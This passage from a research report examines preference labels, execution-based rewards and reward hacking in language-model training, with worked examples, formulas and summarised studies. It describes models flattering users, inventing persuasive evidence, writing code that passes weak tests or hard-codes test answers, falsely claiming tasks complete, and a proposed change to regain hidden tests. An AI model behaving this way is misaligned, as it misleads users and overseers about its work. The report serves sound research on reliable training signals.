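- The rate of disagreement between AI and human labels is known to be limited, and the correction works best when it is small.

A second version of the method doesn't need the Bradley-Terry formula and makes a weaker assumption about coverage. Its error also shrinks if the developer has a good estimate of either the human preferences or the process that generated the responses in the human sample.

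In their main tests, Xia and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels at random, then restored the correct labels for a fifth of the data. They also tested labels from a small language model, using a larger one in place of people. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat the comparison answers. Where they tested two settings, it gives the result for the less random one.

| Task | All labels treated alike | Corrected | Every label right |
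|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small model's labels | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction recovered most of the loss in all four tests, but random flips don't reproduce the systematic bias the method is meant to remove. The small model's labels are a better test because its mistakes may follow features of the text. With those labels, the correction closed about 60% of the gap, compared with over 75% in each of the other tests.

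The mathematics would work just as well if annotators supplied the cheap labels and unit tests supplied the trusted ones. The trusted sample can correct a readability bias only if it includes enough pairs in which the readable output fails. If only 5% of pairs are like that, a random sample of 500 contains about 25 of them, too few to estimate the bias precisely. The developer could deliberately test more of these pairs and give each one less weight in the average, so that they don't count for more than their share of the training data.

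## What does a model learn when it is trained on people's approval?

A reward model that slightly overrates tidy programs does little harm if a developer only uses it to grade a few finished answers. Training a policy on its scores is riskier, because the policy moves towards whatever scores highest, and some outputs score highest only because the reward model overrates them.

### How a small error grows

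The effect is easiest to see in best-of-N selection, where the policy writes N candidate answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Suppose a policy writes three kinds of program for the second-largest task. Sixty percent are messy and obviously broken, and score 0. Another 39% are correct loops, and score 1. The remaining 1% are tidy one-liners that fail on repeated values, and score 1.85 because the 70–30 vote in the earlier example put them 0.85 points ahead of the loop.

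A one-liner wins whenever one is among the candidates. A correct loop wins if there is no one-liner and at least one candidate works, which has probability `0.99^N − 0.6^N`.

| Candidates | Average score of the winner | Winner is correct | Winner is tidy but broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 39% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 83% | 4% |
| 8 | 1.05 | 91% | 8% |
| 64 | 1.40 | 53% | 47% |
| 256 | 1.79 | 8% | 92% |

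With up to about eight candidates, the reward model helps by filtering out messy programs. Beyond that, the score rises only because a one-liner appears more often. A developer who watched only the score would see steady progress throughout.

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so a lead of 0.01 would give the same percentages of correct and broken winners. The size of the lead also matters in reinforcement learning, because the ideal policy weights each output by exp(score / β), as in the earlier example. One-liners would still make up only 4% of the programs at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 they would outnumber correct loops by more than 100 to one.

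Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general formula for this shift. If a fraction p of the starting model's outputs have some feature, and each output's weight is exp(score / β), then

`change in p = p(1 − p) × (average weight with the feature − average weight without it) / (average weight of all outputs)`

If the starting model almost never produces a feature, the feature therefore stays rare under gentle training, but a few outputs with very high scores can dominate the averages under strong training, as the one-liners do at β = 0.1.

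Shapira and colleagues also use the formula to trace the shift back to the labels. They assume unlimited labels and a reward model that fits them perfectly. Under gentle training, the shift then depends on the annotators' average log-odds over pairs in which only one output has the feature, so strong preferences count for more than weak ones. Suppose 55% of annotators choose the readable failure in nine pairs out of ten, but 95% choose the working program in the tenth. The average log-odds of choosing the readable failure are −0.11, so working programs score higher on average even though annotators favored the failure in most pairs. One failure can outweigh several slight preferences for tidiness, but only if annotators notice it.

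### When more optimisation makes outputs worse

In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in a simulation. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and optimised outputs against other reward models trained on its preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) recount in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the gold score at first rose with the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and then fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports a similar decline with DPO.

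Aouad and colleagues tested how the amount of preference data changes the result. Their 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and they used these labels to train reward models of 0.6 to four billion parameters. Each reward model then picked from up to 8,192 candidate answers to each of 128 new requests. The researchers recorded the highest average gold score each reward model reached at any number of candidates.

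They also proved a limit on the improvement under simplified assumptions:

`gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))`

M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted divergence, σ the spread of true rewards, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. If p is 1 and K is large, increasing M from a thousand to a million raises the limit by only 38%. In the experiments, the peak score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. The trend held when random noise changed a third of the labels.

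The gold model in these experiments both supplies the labels and scores the results, so its preferences are treated as correct. If it gave high scores to tidy programs that didn't work, more data would help the policy produce them. The experiments therefore measure how far training drifts from the annotator's preferences, and can't show how far those preferences are from what works. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train a policy or use human preferences.

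Optimising a flawed score doesn't always lead to a decline in quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every output, and so still ranks the best output first. Errors do harm when they favour the outputs that optimisation is likely to find.

### More approval, but no more correct answers

Wen and colleagues measured the gap between what people approve of and what is correct, which these simulations leave out. They trained language models with PPO on two tasks and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training.

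In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it separately with two reward models. One was trained on judgments of similar arguments by people who had no time limit. The other was a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. In the second task, a model wrote Python programs for difficult algorithmic problems.

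Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code on tests they wrote themselves. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which model produced each output. The table shows how the results changed with training. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct.

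| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, people judged the answers less accurately than chance.

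Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The increase therefore means that the trained model's wrong outputs were more convincing, not that it failed on different questions. Judging from their sampling method, this comparison used about 100 questions in each setting, so the exact sizes of the increases are uncertain.

The direction of the change is more certain. The error rate went up for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. The evidence is weakest for programming (p = 0.049, against 0.003 for both question-answering settings), where there were only ten evaluators. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

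In question answering, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained model's was more persuasive. It supported one wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model's arguments were also more consistent, while the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easier to spot.

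### The programs passed the tests that people thought of

Wen and colleagues trained the programming model on test results instead of human preferences because they had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model. They first watched people evaluate programs and found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. The researchers therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, meaning the two that the original model's programs passed most often.

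This reward correlated with the evaluators' judgments at 0.59, almost as well as those judgments correlated with one another (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49). The reward imitated the evaluators well, but the programming result is still evidence about training on weak tests. Of the three settings, general question answering used the reward closest to ordinary preference labels, because that reward came from people's choices between two outputs.

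Training also made the wrong programs less readable. They had fewer helper functions, which split a program into named parts, and more branching paths. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on tests. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the original model's typically failed the first.

In one pair, both programs were wrong. The original model put its main check in a separate function, where evaluators easily found the mistake. The trained model wrote nested loops and conditions, and its program passed every test the evaluators tried. But it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests, while the original model's program, which people rejected, passed 58.3%.

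The trained model also wrote fewer lines that people recognise as risky, such as one that looks up an item before the start of a list. Evaluators often searched for these lines first. Avoiding them removes some bugs, along with clues that lead people to other bugs.

Training on approval favours whatever easily checked cue the judge relies on, which isn't always readability. If quick readers judge the second-largest programs by their looks, training favours the tidy one-liner. A judge that runs each program on [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] favours any program that returns 4, however ugly, and the reward doesn't encourage the model to handle lists like [5, 5, 3], where the largest number repeats. The reward in this experiment gave no credit for readability, so writing code that was harder to read didn't lower the model's reward.

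Wen and colleagues didn't test whether the complex code itself caused the evaluators' mistakes. They could have rewritten the trained model's wrong programs more clearly, without changing what the programs did, and checked whether people then caught more of the errors.

### Training on correctness instead

To check whether the convincing errors were a side effect of reinforcement learning itself rather than of the reward, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward. People then judged outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than before. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused most of the problem.

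Programming evaluators also became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better. In question answering, the reward depended only on the final answer, so the model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and people often said they were unsure. Training for correctness avoided most of the misleading persuasion, but it didn't teach the model to explain correct answers well.

The researchers also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did hardly better than guessing on this one.

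Both models had seven billion parameters and were far weaker than today's models. A stronger model would solve more of these problems, leaving fewer wrong answers for people to accept, but its remaining errors might be harder to spot. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger. It also covers only two kinds of task.

### Learning a habit that nobody likes

A policy can learn a feature from preference labels even when the annotators dislike that feature. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* with a seven-billion-parameter model. They had deliberately made it respond to requests containing "can you" with either a good answer that kept mentioning AI or a bad one that usually didn't, each about half the time.

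GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each request, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. In 41% of pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, while in 0.1% only the rejected one did. But when two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without "AI" higher 79% of the time. The reward model trained on its rankings still gave the answer with "AI" the higher score in 77% of similar pairs. Training the policy with either PPO or DPO raised the share of its answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%.

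To check that people would produce similar labels, Hahm and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to pick the best and worst of four answers to each request, and analysed 993 sets of answers. In 36% of the sets, the best answer mentioned AI and the worst didn't, while the reverse happened in 1.3%. The researchers didn't train a model on these choices, so they confirmed only the labelling step.

The researchers created the bad answers in the main experiment by asking for harmful instructions, so those answers were very bad. But the habit of mentioning AI also spread when the answers that mentioned it were only slightly better than the others. In that case, choosing the best of 16 answers raised the share that mentioned AI from 11% to 33%. The share didn't rise when the two kinds were about equally good. In another test, the researchers added pairs that favoured the habit to ordinary preference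 data, and the habit spread even when those pairs made up only 5% of the total.

Readability could spread in the same way if a policy's more readable programs are usually its better ones. Hahm and colleagues tried three reward models designed to resist such accidental associations. Two held the habit to 59% and 67% of answers, but they also limited the improvement in quality. With the third, the habit reached 100%. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training produces associations this strong.

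### Rewarding agreement

A response can also win approval by agreeing with the user, whether or not it is correct. Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on 30 to 40% of the questions.

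The researchers then used best-of-N selection on responses that the model wrote without being told whether to agree. Selecting from more candidates increased agreement with the user's mistake on questions where agreement had scored higher, and increased corrections on the others. The same reward model can therefore make a policy more truthful on some questions and less truthful on others, and an average across all questions could hide the drop in truthfulness.

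*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar conflict between satisfaction and accuracy. After RLHF, over 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, an increase of 48% over the original model. In a marketplace test, the trained model made more unverified claims and more often misled with technically true statements.

The best-known case in a public product is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. Shapira and colleagues cite a report from that year in which OpenAI attributes a decline in behaviour to giving short-term preference signals too much weight in training. That fits their explanation, but a company's account of one update can't separate the effect of user approval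 from everything else that changed. A controlled test would train the same starting model twice, with and without the approval signal, and compare how often each version endorses users' mistakes.

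## When should labels come from execution, and where do those labels fail?

When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for correctness instead of approval, the models solved more problems and misled people less. For programs, a developer can get such a reward by running the code against tests. A preference for readable code can't affect the resulting execution label, but every gap and mistake in the tests carries over to it.

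The policy writes several outputs for the same request, and a program runs each one and scores the result. The developer can pair a high-scoring output with a low-scoring one and train on the pairs as if a person had chosen between them. If the scores are finely graded, the developer can require a minimum gap between the two scores to exclude near-ties. Alternatively, the developer can train on the scores directly, which researchers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

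Suppose the policy writes eight programs for the second-largest task, and three of them pass the test on [5, 5, 3]. Pairing each pass with each failure gives 15 preference labels, all in favour of a program that handles this list. RLVR often uses an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each score with the others for the same request:

`advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores`

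If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, each passing program gets an advantage of +1.29 and each failing one −0.77. Training then makes the passing programs more probable and the failing ones less probable. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the request.

### Unit tests as labels for programs

Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024) give an early example of the pairing method in *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*. They collected programming problems and tests from sites such as LeetCode and had a model write eight solutions to each problem. They labeled a solution as chosen if it passed every test and as rejected otherwise. They then kept one random pair per problem, about 3,000 in all, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

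CodeQwen1.5, a model with seven billion parameters, improved from 82.9% to 87.8% on HumanEval, solving eight more of its 164 problems. It also improved from 77.4% to 82.9% on HumanEval+, which has the same problems but many more tests, so it hadn't just learned to pass weak tests.

The failing programs seem to be an important part of the training data. Miao and colleagues also trained on the passing programs alone. They write that this improved the models too, but in their results the score was lower in nine of 12 comparisons and higher in only one. Using the model's own programs also helped. When they trained DeepSeek-Coder on pairs written by CodeQwen, it did worse on three of four benchmarks than it had before training.

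Miao and colleagues argue that DPO learns finer distinctions than pass or fail, and show two pairs of wrong programs to which the trained model gives different scores. But the two programs in the second pair do the same thing on every input. One puts the logic on a single line and the other uses two statements, and the model scores the single-line version 0.74 points higher. Both programs would get the same results on any test, so the model can't have learned from the tests that one works better. Labels from execution don't stop a model from learning a style preference, because they don't constrain its choice between outputs that work equally well.

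More recent systems also use execution to train models that write tests. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains a model to turn a bug report into a test and to repair the program using the result. It rewards a test when correct repairs pass and incorrect ones fail. If a technical fault interrupts any of the runs, *ExecCritic* leaves the whole attempt out of training, because counting the fault as a failed test would create a false label.

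### Search results as labels for queries

A search query's label has to come from what the search engine returns, because a query doesn't pass or fail on its own. The wording that looks best to people often doesn't retrieve the best results. *Adaptive Query Rewriting* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdaQR, which needs only the answer to each question, not human preferences or a list of the relevant passages. Conversation datasets already contain these answers.

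They first taught a small model basic rewriting from about 4,000 examples. It then wrote three versions of each question, and a search engine returned five passages for each version. A second language model read each passage with the original conversation and calculated how probable it made the known answer. The score of a rewrite is

`score = sum over the passages of (weight of passage × log-probability of the answer given that passage)`

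where the weights add up to one and favour the passages that the search engine ranked highest. Suppose, to keep the sum short, that one rewrite finds only two passages. The first has a weight of 0.8 and a log-probability of −1, and the second a weight of 0.2 and a log-probability of −6, so the score is −2. If another rewrite scores −5 and the threshold is 1, the two form a pair, and DPO trains the model towards the first. A rewrite that scored −2.5 wouldn't form a pair with the first.

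The threshold matters because the score is only an estimate, and a small lead may not reflect a real difference. But a high threshold excludes close pairs, and Wu's experiments suggest that reward models learn a great deal from them.

The table shows the results on the 100-point scale used earlier for search queries, where 100 means the top result is always relevant. The last column uses the same method, but with labels for the relevant passages instead of the answer's probability.

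| Questions and search engine | Before DPO | AdaQR | With labelled passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC, BM25 | 45.9 | 52.3 | 51.9 |
| QReCC, ANCE | 41.2 | 45.3 | 45.5 |
| TopiOCQA, BM25 | 17.7 | 20.3 | 20.5 |
| TopiOCQA, ANCE | 33.4 | 38.1 | 37.5 |

The cheaper score worked about as well as the labels it replaced. However, an earlier system, RETPO, scored 28.3 on TopiOCQA with BM25, compared with AdaQR's 20.3. RETPO used GPT-4 to write the candidate rewrites and had much more labelled data. Labelling can only identify the best candidate, so the model can learn only so much when all three rewrites are mediocre.

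### Comparing the results of database queries

Text-to-SQL systems turn a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. To label the query, a developer runs it alongside a reference query and compares the results. *Think2SQL* (Papicchio, Cagliero and colleagues, 2025) trained models this way on 9,007 questions from the BIRD benchmark, after removing 421 entries that were duplicates or had a faulty reference query. A faulty reference would have penalised the model for correct answers.

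The simplest reward is 1 if the two results match row by row and 0 otherwise. But a small model may fail all 16 attempts at a hard question and learn nothing from it. Papicchio and colleagues therefore gave partial credit, averaging three measures of how closely the results match. In their example, the query returns the right column plus an unwanted one (0.5 for precision), misses no column (1 for recall) and returns too many rows because it lacks a filter (0.4 for row count). The average, 0.63, counts for 85% of the reward, and the rest depends on the format of the answer. If well formatted, this attempt therefore earns 0.69, compared with 0.15 under the all-or-nothing rule.

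Training raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on BIRD from 47.6% to 56.1%, slightly above the 54.1% GPT-4o scored without this training. The gain is measured against the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much the partial credit contributed.

*ReEx-SQL* (Dai, Xie and colleagues, 2025) combines five rewards, including one for trying out queries on the database before answering. A query that matches the reference word for word can earn 12 points. A correct query in different words can earn up to 11, and so can one that reads an unnecessary table but returns the same result. The table-choice reward measures only how many of the reference's tables and columns appear in the query, so extra ones don't lower the score.

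Two queries can also return the same result by luck. Dai and colleagues report that 88.8% of their model's answers on Spider, another benchmark, matched the reference on the original database. The figure was 83.7% when answers had to match on several databases with different contents. If both figures describe the same set of answers, about one in 17 apparent successes was a coincidence.

### Errors that don't change the result

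*Reward Blindness* (Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines which mistakes persist through training when the reward depends only on the result. In its example, a user asks how many female students are enrolled. The reference query reads only the student table. The model's query also joins the enrolment and course tables, but it returns the same number and gets the full reward. Another query has the right structure but searches for "Female" where the database has "F". It gets 0, the same as a query the model made up entirely.

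The redundant join may be more dangerous than they suggest. Joining students to their enrolments normally produces one row per enrolment, so a student who takes two courses appears twice. Unless the query counts distinct students, the counts with and without the join match only if the number of enrolments by female students happens to equal the number of female students. Testing on a second database with different contents would expose the mistake. If the query does count distinct students and all of them have enrolments, the join only wastes time, and comparing results will not reveal it.

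Nair and colleagues define a reward's sensitivity to an error as the difference the error makes to the average reward:

`sensitivity = | average reward with the error − average reward without it |`

They prove that if the sensitivity is zero, queries with the error get the same average advantage as queries without it. Training then does not systematically remove the error, although the error may still become rarer or more common if it tends to occur with something that does affect the reward.

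At the start of the simulation, 30% of queries had a faulty condition, such as "Female", and 20% had a faulty join. When faulty joins never changed the query's result, their rate was still 20% after 2,000 training steps, while the rate of faulty conditions fell to 0.4%. When 30% of faulty joins changed the result, the faulty-join rate fell to 5.4% after 500 steps. Adding separate checks for joins and conditions lowered it to 2.1%, or 3.3% when the checks were often wrong. The simulated policy was only a pair of error probabilities, not a language model, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show how a real model's behavior would change.

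The problem may be fairly small in practice. An automatic detector flagged a suspicious join in 5.1% of queries from CHESS, the most accurate of four systems that Nair and colleagues analysed. Nearly half of the flagged queries gave the right result. So only about 2% of all CHESS queries had a flagged join that a reward based on results would not penalize, and some of those were probably false alarms.

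Nair and colleagues propose giving the result at least half of the weight and dividing the rest among checks of the query's structure that take little compute. A false alarm from these checks then can't push a correct query below an incorrect one. The "Female" query would earn credit for its joins but not for its condition, so it would rank above a query that gets both wrong.

### Tests that reject correct programs

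A test suite has a false positive when it accepts a faulty program and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports many false negatives in this benchmark, which experts had already checked. Its 500 tasks come from real software projects. In each task, the model receives a description of a problem and writes a repair, which must pass tests written by the project's programmers.

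OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that the description didn't mention. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used any other name failed.
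- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description hadn't asked for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% can't be generalized to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that o3 often failed, and flawed tests are one cause of failure. The 82 tasks make up 16% of all 500. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that accept faulty repairs, since a task with such tests is easier to pass and therefore less likely to be in the sample.

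Narrow tests favour models that have already seen the answer. The test for one task required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't explicitly call for. GPT-5.2, while solving the task, recalled which version of the software had introduced the parameter. Using such a test as a training reward would favour guessing or remembering names over repairing the software.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. In one review, AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken. A separate team of software engineers judged 34.1% broken, and OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post, describes an independent audit that found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, a narrower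 category than broken.

This time the reviewers also found tests that accept incomplete repairs. The engineers chose this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the tasks and the agent review in 4.1%. Models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. To score that high, even a model that solved every sound task would also need to pass broken tasks amounting to between 8 and 14% of the benchmark. Incomplete tests could explain many of these passes, and copying could explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had taken solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

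### How training responds to faulty tests

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when training still succeeds with a faulty judge, whether that judge is a test suite or a person. The answer depends on a single number:

`J = share of correct outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted`

J is the share of correct answers a judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In a mathematical model of GRPO, training eliminates wrong answers if J is above zero and makes them dominant if J is below zero. A judge that accepts 60% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.3, so training works but takes longer. The researchers found the same turning point when they trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python and deliberately corrupted its rewards.

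In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, people accepted 47.9% of the trained model's wrong programs. Their approval would be a useful reward for further training only if they accepted a larger share of its correct programs.

An average J can hide a gap in the tests, though. The earlier policy writes 60% messy programs that fail, 39% correct loops and 1% tidy one-liners that are also wrong. If the programs are tested only on [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], the test accepts every loop and one-liner and rejects every messy program, so J is 0.98. Once training has removed the messy programs, the only wrong programs left are the one-liners, which the test still accepts, so J falls to zero.

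At that point the one-liners make up about 2.5% of the programs, and the test scores them no higher than the loops. In the earlier example, they took over because the reward model scored them higher. In the model of Rad and colleagues, when several kinds of output earn the same reward, training gradually settles on whichever was most common at the start. Here that is the correct loop, but it would be the one-liner if the starting model had written more one-liners than loops.

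In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how such gaps affect real training. Zhang trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model using the original tests from the MBPP benchmark, about three per task, and another copy using about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Everything else was the same, and Zhang repeated the comparison five times.

The original tests overstated the first model's success by 8.4 percentage points. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed real bugs in about 48%. Zhang did not confirm bugs in the rest, so the extra tests can also reject programs with nothing clearly wrong.

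Yet the two models scored almost the same on new tasks, with the second only 0.2 points ahead. The share of faulty programs that earned a reward didn't grow from the start of training, and the untrained model wrote the same wrong programs. The weak tests seem to have left existing mistakes in place without adding new ones, much as the second-largest example suggests. These were small models trained for only 400 steps on short problems, so the result may not hold for stronger models or longer training.

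### Learning to pass without solving the task

Weak tests can do much more harm when correct solutions are rare. Suppose that in 1,000 attempts at a hard problem, a policy writes one correct solution and 20 programs that just store the expected answers to the tests. Then 20 of the 21 passing programs are fake, and training on the test results mostly teaches the policy to store answers.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) measured how often models cheat after RLVR. On LeetCode programming problems, which were harder than those the models had trained on, 10 to 14% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. In a preliminary experiment in *CoHARL* (2026), the share of attempts in which an eight-billion-parameter model falsely presented a task as complete rose from 31% to 78% within ten training steps. The reward combined test results with a judge's scores, so the tests may not have caused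 the increase.

A model can also exploit tests without further training, by revising its program until they pass. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, ranging from a data parser to an operating system. The agents could run tests of individual features, such as joining tables or grouping rows in a database. Hidden tests combined those features in ways the instructions already required.

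Nearly all the agents passed almost every visible test, but many did far worse on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks with over 25,000. One agent that had to build a compiler wrote a 2,900-line table of the test inputs instead.

Zhao and colleagues go too far in calling the whole gap "reward hacking", because an agent that isn't gaming the tests may still build features that work separately but not together. The distinction matters less for labelling, since the program would pass the visible tests and get a good label either way. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so newer models may do better.

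### Stronger tests and hidden tests

Coverage, the number of a program's lines that a test suite runs, is easy to exploit as a measure of the suite's quality. The check `second_largest([5, 5, 3]) is not None` runs all of a one-line function that returns 5, but it would pass for any number. *Ockhamareto* (2026) therefore gives no credit for coverage when it trains a model to write tests. It gives 80% of the weight to the share of deliberately broken programs that the tests catch and 20% to the share of tests that a correct program passes.

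*SWE-ABS* (2026) applies a similar idea to SWE-bench. It creates plausible but wrong repairs that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests to reject them. It also tries to avoid requiring details of the original repair, since stricter tests could otherwise reject more correct repairs even as they accept fewer wrong ones. If the developer wants fast programs, the tests have to run long enough to show a difference in speed, so *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) adds longer-running tests.

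A developer can find many of the weak tests before training. Zhang took 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Tasks with higher counts also tended to reward a larger number of faulty programs during training (rank correlation 0.80).

Hiding the tests stops a model from copying the expected answers or fitting its program to them. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), letting coding agents see the tests from earlier requests raised their pass rates on the next request by four to five points. Part of the gain was legitimate, because the tests helped the agents avoid breaking features that already worked. But the tests also revealed names and conventions that later tests relied on.

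Hidden tests also need protection. *CoHARL* lets one model rewrite the software that runs another. In one set of runs, a safeguard rejected all six proposed changes because they would have restored access to the hidden tests. Hidden tests can also miss cases. If they never include a repeated largest value, a policy that trains on their results can still learn to write the one-liner.

### Choosing between a test and a person

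When one program in a pair works and the other doesn't, a test suite mislabels the pair only if it both accepts the faulty program and rejects the correct one. If it makes only one of these mistakes, both programs get the same result and the developer can discard the pair. The table compares the programmers in Liu and colleagues' study with a hypothetical test suite that accepts 80% of correct programs and 10% of faulty ones, assuming its two kinds of mistake are independent.

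| | Right label | No label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three programmers | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
| Imaginary test suite | 72% | 26% | 2% |

Among labeled pairs, the programmers are wrong 7% of the time and the test suite 2.7%. The suite would have to accept about 23% of faulty programs before its labels were wrong as often as the programmers' labels. Even a mediocre test suite can therefore produce better labels than experienced programmers, if the developer only wants correctness.

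The choice between execution labels and human labels depends on how easily a policy can exploit their errors, as well as how often those errors occur. A test that occasionally fails because the computer is busy does little damage, since the failures don't favour any kind of program. A test that always accepts stored answers is worse, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall, because a policy can learn to produce them. People's errors can be exploitable too, as the trained models of Wen and colleagues showed. A label is safer when the policy is less likely to find and repeat its mistakes, which a developer can estimate by inspecting the highest-scoring outputs as training proceeds.

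Some faults escape both execution and human preference labels. The program that let an attacker insert a command ran normally on ordinary input, and all three programmers preferred it. A test with malicious input would have caught the fault, but somebody has to think of that test. Human judgment is also still necessary for qualities that ordinary tests don't measure, such as how easy the code is to maintain.

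For programs, annotators' time may be better spent improving the tests than choosing between outputs. The programmers in the study by Liu and colleagues took 6.8 minutes each to judge a pair, so three of them spent about 20 minutes in total on one label. If they spent that time finding the missing test on [5, 5, 3], that test would help label every program the policy wrote for the task.

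## How can labels be chosen when the output cannot be executed?

A developer can't test a shopping recommendation, a memory aid or a piece of medical advice by executing it, as they could a program. They can instead let people use the output and record what happens to them, which gives an outcome label. Or they can have annotators judge the output by reading it, and give them more time, knowledge or tools before they choose.

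### Rating advice after following it

In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a customer chooses between three products, such as televisions, and has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. The customer has to ask the shop's chatbot, which knows every product's features. *RLHS* scores the result by its true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a television without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable television scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. If the cheapest 8K television costs $1,438, buying another 8K model for $1,860 scores 0.77.

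When customers rate the chatbot at the end of the conversation, they have to guess how the purchase will turn out. The chatbot can improve that guess, and its rating, by claiming that a television has 8K resolution when it doesn't. Liang and colleagues therefore moved the judgment to after the purchase:

1. The customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy.
2. A language model simulates the outcome, for example that the television turns out not to have 8K resolution.
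3. An evaluator who knows the outcome compares the chatbot with another shop's and picks the better one.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on these choices with PPO or DPO as usual.

The simulator doesn't take the conversation as input, so a false claim can't change the outcome it produces. But the chatbot still influences what the customer buys. If the simulator always overrated one product, training would favour recommending it.

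Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, the evaluator and the simulator during the training of a much smaller, seven-billion-parameter chatbot. After PPO on end-of-conversation judgments, the chatbot scored 0.97 for satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. Training with hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised utility to 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model replaced Llama as the simulator.

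The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots, which they had trained with DPO.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

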